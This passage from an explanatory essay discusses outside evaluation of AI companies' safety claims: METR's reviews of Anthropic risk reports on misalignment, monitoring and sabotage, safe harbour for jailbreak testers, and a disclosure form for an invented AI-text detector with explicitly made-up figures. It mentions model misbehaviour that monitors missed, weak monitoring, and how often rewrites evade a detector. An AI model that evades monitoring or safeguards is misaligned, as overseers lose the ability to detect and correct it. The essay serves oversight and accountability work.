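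The other two OpenAI agreements show how differently companies can use the word "assessment". METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including cases the company's monitors missed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, though it will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. He welcomed the four agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce's announcement supports that argument, since it describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

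Most of this work concerns the behaviour of models and the systems that monitor them inside the company, so it may not reveal much about the filters customers depend on. The consulting firm Accenture will test model safeguards at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), but Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

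*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has also disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but banks can't remove those examiners.

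These objections are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But an evaluator without legal power can still tell the public that a company's evidence is weak, as METR did in October 2026.

### How METR checked one claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It argues in part that safeguards would probably prevent several kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. These safeguards include automated monitoring of how staff use the models, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running AI.

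Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported the claim but not whether the monitoring worked in practice.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

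How long a risk stays low depends on why it is low. Good monitoring might also protect people from the next model, but protection that depends on a model's limitations ends when a more capable model arrives. Someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers don't know whether a company has blocked other, less favourable reviews.

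METR had the right to disclose any redactions in its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had publicly written that AI was accelerating its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but didn't tell readers how close to 2 that estimate was. A developer could describe a filter's detection rate in the same misleading way.

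An outside review can also lead a company to correct its claims. In May 2026, METR (2026) published both its original review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and an updated one, and expected the company to revise the public version of the report in line with the update.

### Is a trusted evaluator enough?

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on experts' private judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to apply. Public evidence would let other researchers find mistakes in the methods as well as the conclusions.

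This argument is even stronger for detectors and filters, because people already know how to measure their error rates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, who said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Readers have to trust METR's judgment that a filter is good unless it also publishes the test procedure and the number of failures, which would let another team check whether the next version does better.

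In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposed a useful format in which evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results. "Our safeguards are strong" is too vague for this, but "fewer than 5% of skilled attackers get past the filter within 100 tries" would work if the developer defines "skilled" and "get past". Evaluators can also separate public evidence from private evidence, as METR (2026) did in a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can then see how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

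### Protecting people who test without permission

Embedded evaluators test what the company has agreed to show them. Other researchers often find different problems, but they can break a product's terms of use in the process, because testing a filter requires the same kind of requests as attacking it. A company that suspends accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts will also suspend honest testers.

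AI researchers have called for a "safe harbour" in which companies promise not to sue people or close their accounts for good-faith testing. The promise about accounts matters because a researcher who loses access halfway through a study can't finish it, even if nobody threatens legal action.

Researchers who test safeguards have limited protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether a study of biased or harmful answers would count as security research. Programmes that invite reports, such as Anthropic's for possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, are safer for researchers, but the company decides what the programme covers.

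Companies worry that criminals would claim to be researchers when caught. A safe harbour can deal with this by setting conditions on testers' conduct. It could require them to register an account, avoid other people's data, stop once they have shown the problem and report it privately first. They should be free to publish after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, with dangerous details removed. Without a deadline, a company could accept the report and keep the finding secret indefinitely. Laws against removing watermarks would need a similar exception for research.

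### When a developer withdraws a tool

A withdrawal notice should give the date, the versions affected, the reason and the evidence, including the latest error rates. It should also tell people what to do about results they have already used. Nikon warned photographers that their existing credentials were no longer valid, but OpenAI's note about its text classifier didn't advise teachers to review accusations based on the tool.

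Product recalls are one example to follow. In the United States, a company that learns that a consumer product may pose a substantial hazard normally has to tell the safety regulator within 24 hours. The recall notice describes the product and the danger and gives instructions for getting a repair, replacement or refund. AI developers could disclose a weak safeguard just as quickly and tell users what to do about it. Their task is easier in one way, because they can switch off an online tool for everyone at once, while a manufacturer has to reach every owner of a faulty product.

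Switching off a detector doesn't undo the decisions people made with it. A student may still have a misconduct finding on file, and a study may still contain the detector's wrong scores. Similarly, later papers may still depend on a paper after a journal retracts it. The journal normally keeps the retracted paper online and marks it clearly, so that readers can see what was wrong. People often continue to cite retracted papers despite this, so an AI developer should email its users as well as post a notice.

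When a developer shuts down an online classifier, researchers usually lose all access to it and can't rerun old experiments, as will happen when Perspective closes. The developer should keep the last version and any earlier versions used in important studies, and let approved researchers submit text to them. If even that would help people evade similar filters still in use, the developer could instead publish the classifier's scores on a fixed collection of texts.

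The timing of a withdrawal depends on the reason for it. A company that closes a working service can give its users months to find a replacement. If a security flaw makes a tool's results false, the company should suspend the tool immediately, tell users the same day not to rely on it, and publish the technical details after the flaw is fixed.

### Could fuller disclosure do harm?

If a developer published a filter's detection rate for each subject, attackers could see where the filter is weakest. The developer could instead give those rates to an outside evaluator and publish only the overall rate and the lowest rate, without naming the subject. Attackers would learn that a weak area exists, which they probably assumed already, and customers would know how weak it is.

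Companies may also suffer for publishing bad results, because critics, regulators and claimants' lawyers can use an admission like the one OpenAI made about its classifier. If disclosure is voluntary, the companies with the worst tools have the most reason to say nothing.

Large customers could reduce this problem without a new law by refusing to buy a detector unless the vendor completes a standard form. A blank entry would count against the vendor. Regulators could also penalize vendors less if they disclose flaws promptly and more if they conceal them. They shouldn't promise immunity, because a student who loses a place at university is no better off if the vendor was candid about its error rate.

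The objection about delay is stronger when an existing product is causing harm, as Grok was in January 2026. A partial filter today may then be better than a well-tested one in two months, and the developer can state plainly which uses it hasn't tested. The objection is weaker when a new product needs the safeguard to be safe enough to launch. Waiting for better tests then delays the product's benefits, but it doesn't leave people exposed to an existing danger.

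### A model disclosure

The following form is for an invented detector, Larkfield 3.2, which a vendor sells to universities. All the numbers are made up.

| Item | Disclosure, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps teachers choose which English essays of at least 500 words to discuss with students. A flag alone is not proof of misconduct. |
| Threshold | 0.92, the default setting, fixed before the test |
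| Human test set | 4,000 essays from 12 universities, written in 2018–21; none used in training |
| AI test set | 2,000 essays by five models on the same topics |
| False positive rate | 20 of 4,000, or 0.5% (95% range: 0.3% to 0.8%) |
| True positive rate | 1,840 of 2,000, or 92% (95% range: 91% to 93%) |
| Results by group | Wrongly flagged 12 of 1,000 essays by non-native speakers (1.2%) and 8 of 3,000 by native speakers (0.3%) |
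| Precision | 95% if AI wrote 10% of the essays; 79% if it wrote 2% |
| AI-polished human essays | Flagged 60 of 1,000 (6%). Universities that allow polishing should count these as mistakes. |
| Attacker assumed | A student who knows about the detector, can see its score and can rewrite the essay repeatedly |
| Adaptive test | Of 200 AI essays flagged at first, 40 escaped after one rewrite (20%), 110 within 10 (55%) and 150 within 50 (75%) |
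| Known failures | Caught only 310 of 500 essays (62%) by a model released after training; not tested on translated essays |
| Outside check | A university team ran the adaptive test. The vendor paid its costs and could correct factual errors but could not block publication. |
| Rules for testers | No lawsuits or account closures for good-faith tests; testers may publish 90 days after reporting a problem |
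| Next test | By 1 March 2027, or within 30 days of a major new AI model's release |
| Changes and withdrawal | Email to all customers with the reason, new error rates and advice on past flags; approved researchers can use version 3.2 for five years after withdrawal |

With the form, a university can work out the consequences for its own students. If AI wrote 2% of the essays, about one flag in five would be wrong. In a class of only non-native speakers, the share would be about two in five, assuming the detector caught AI text equally well. A university that found this unacceptable could ask the vendor for results at a higher threshold, or decide not to use the detector for that class.
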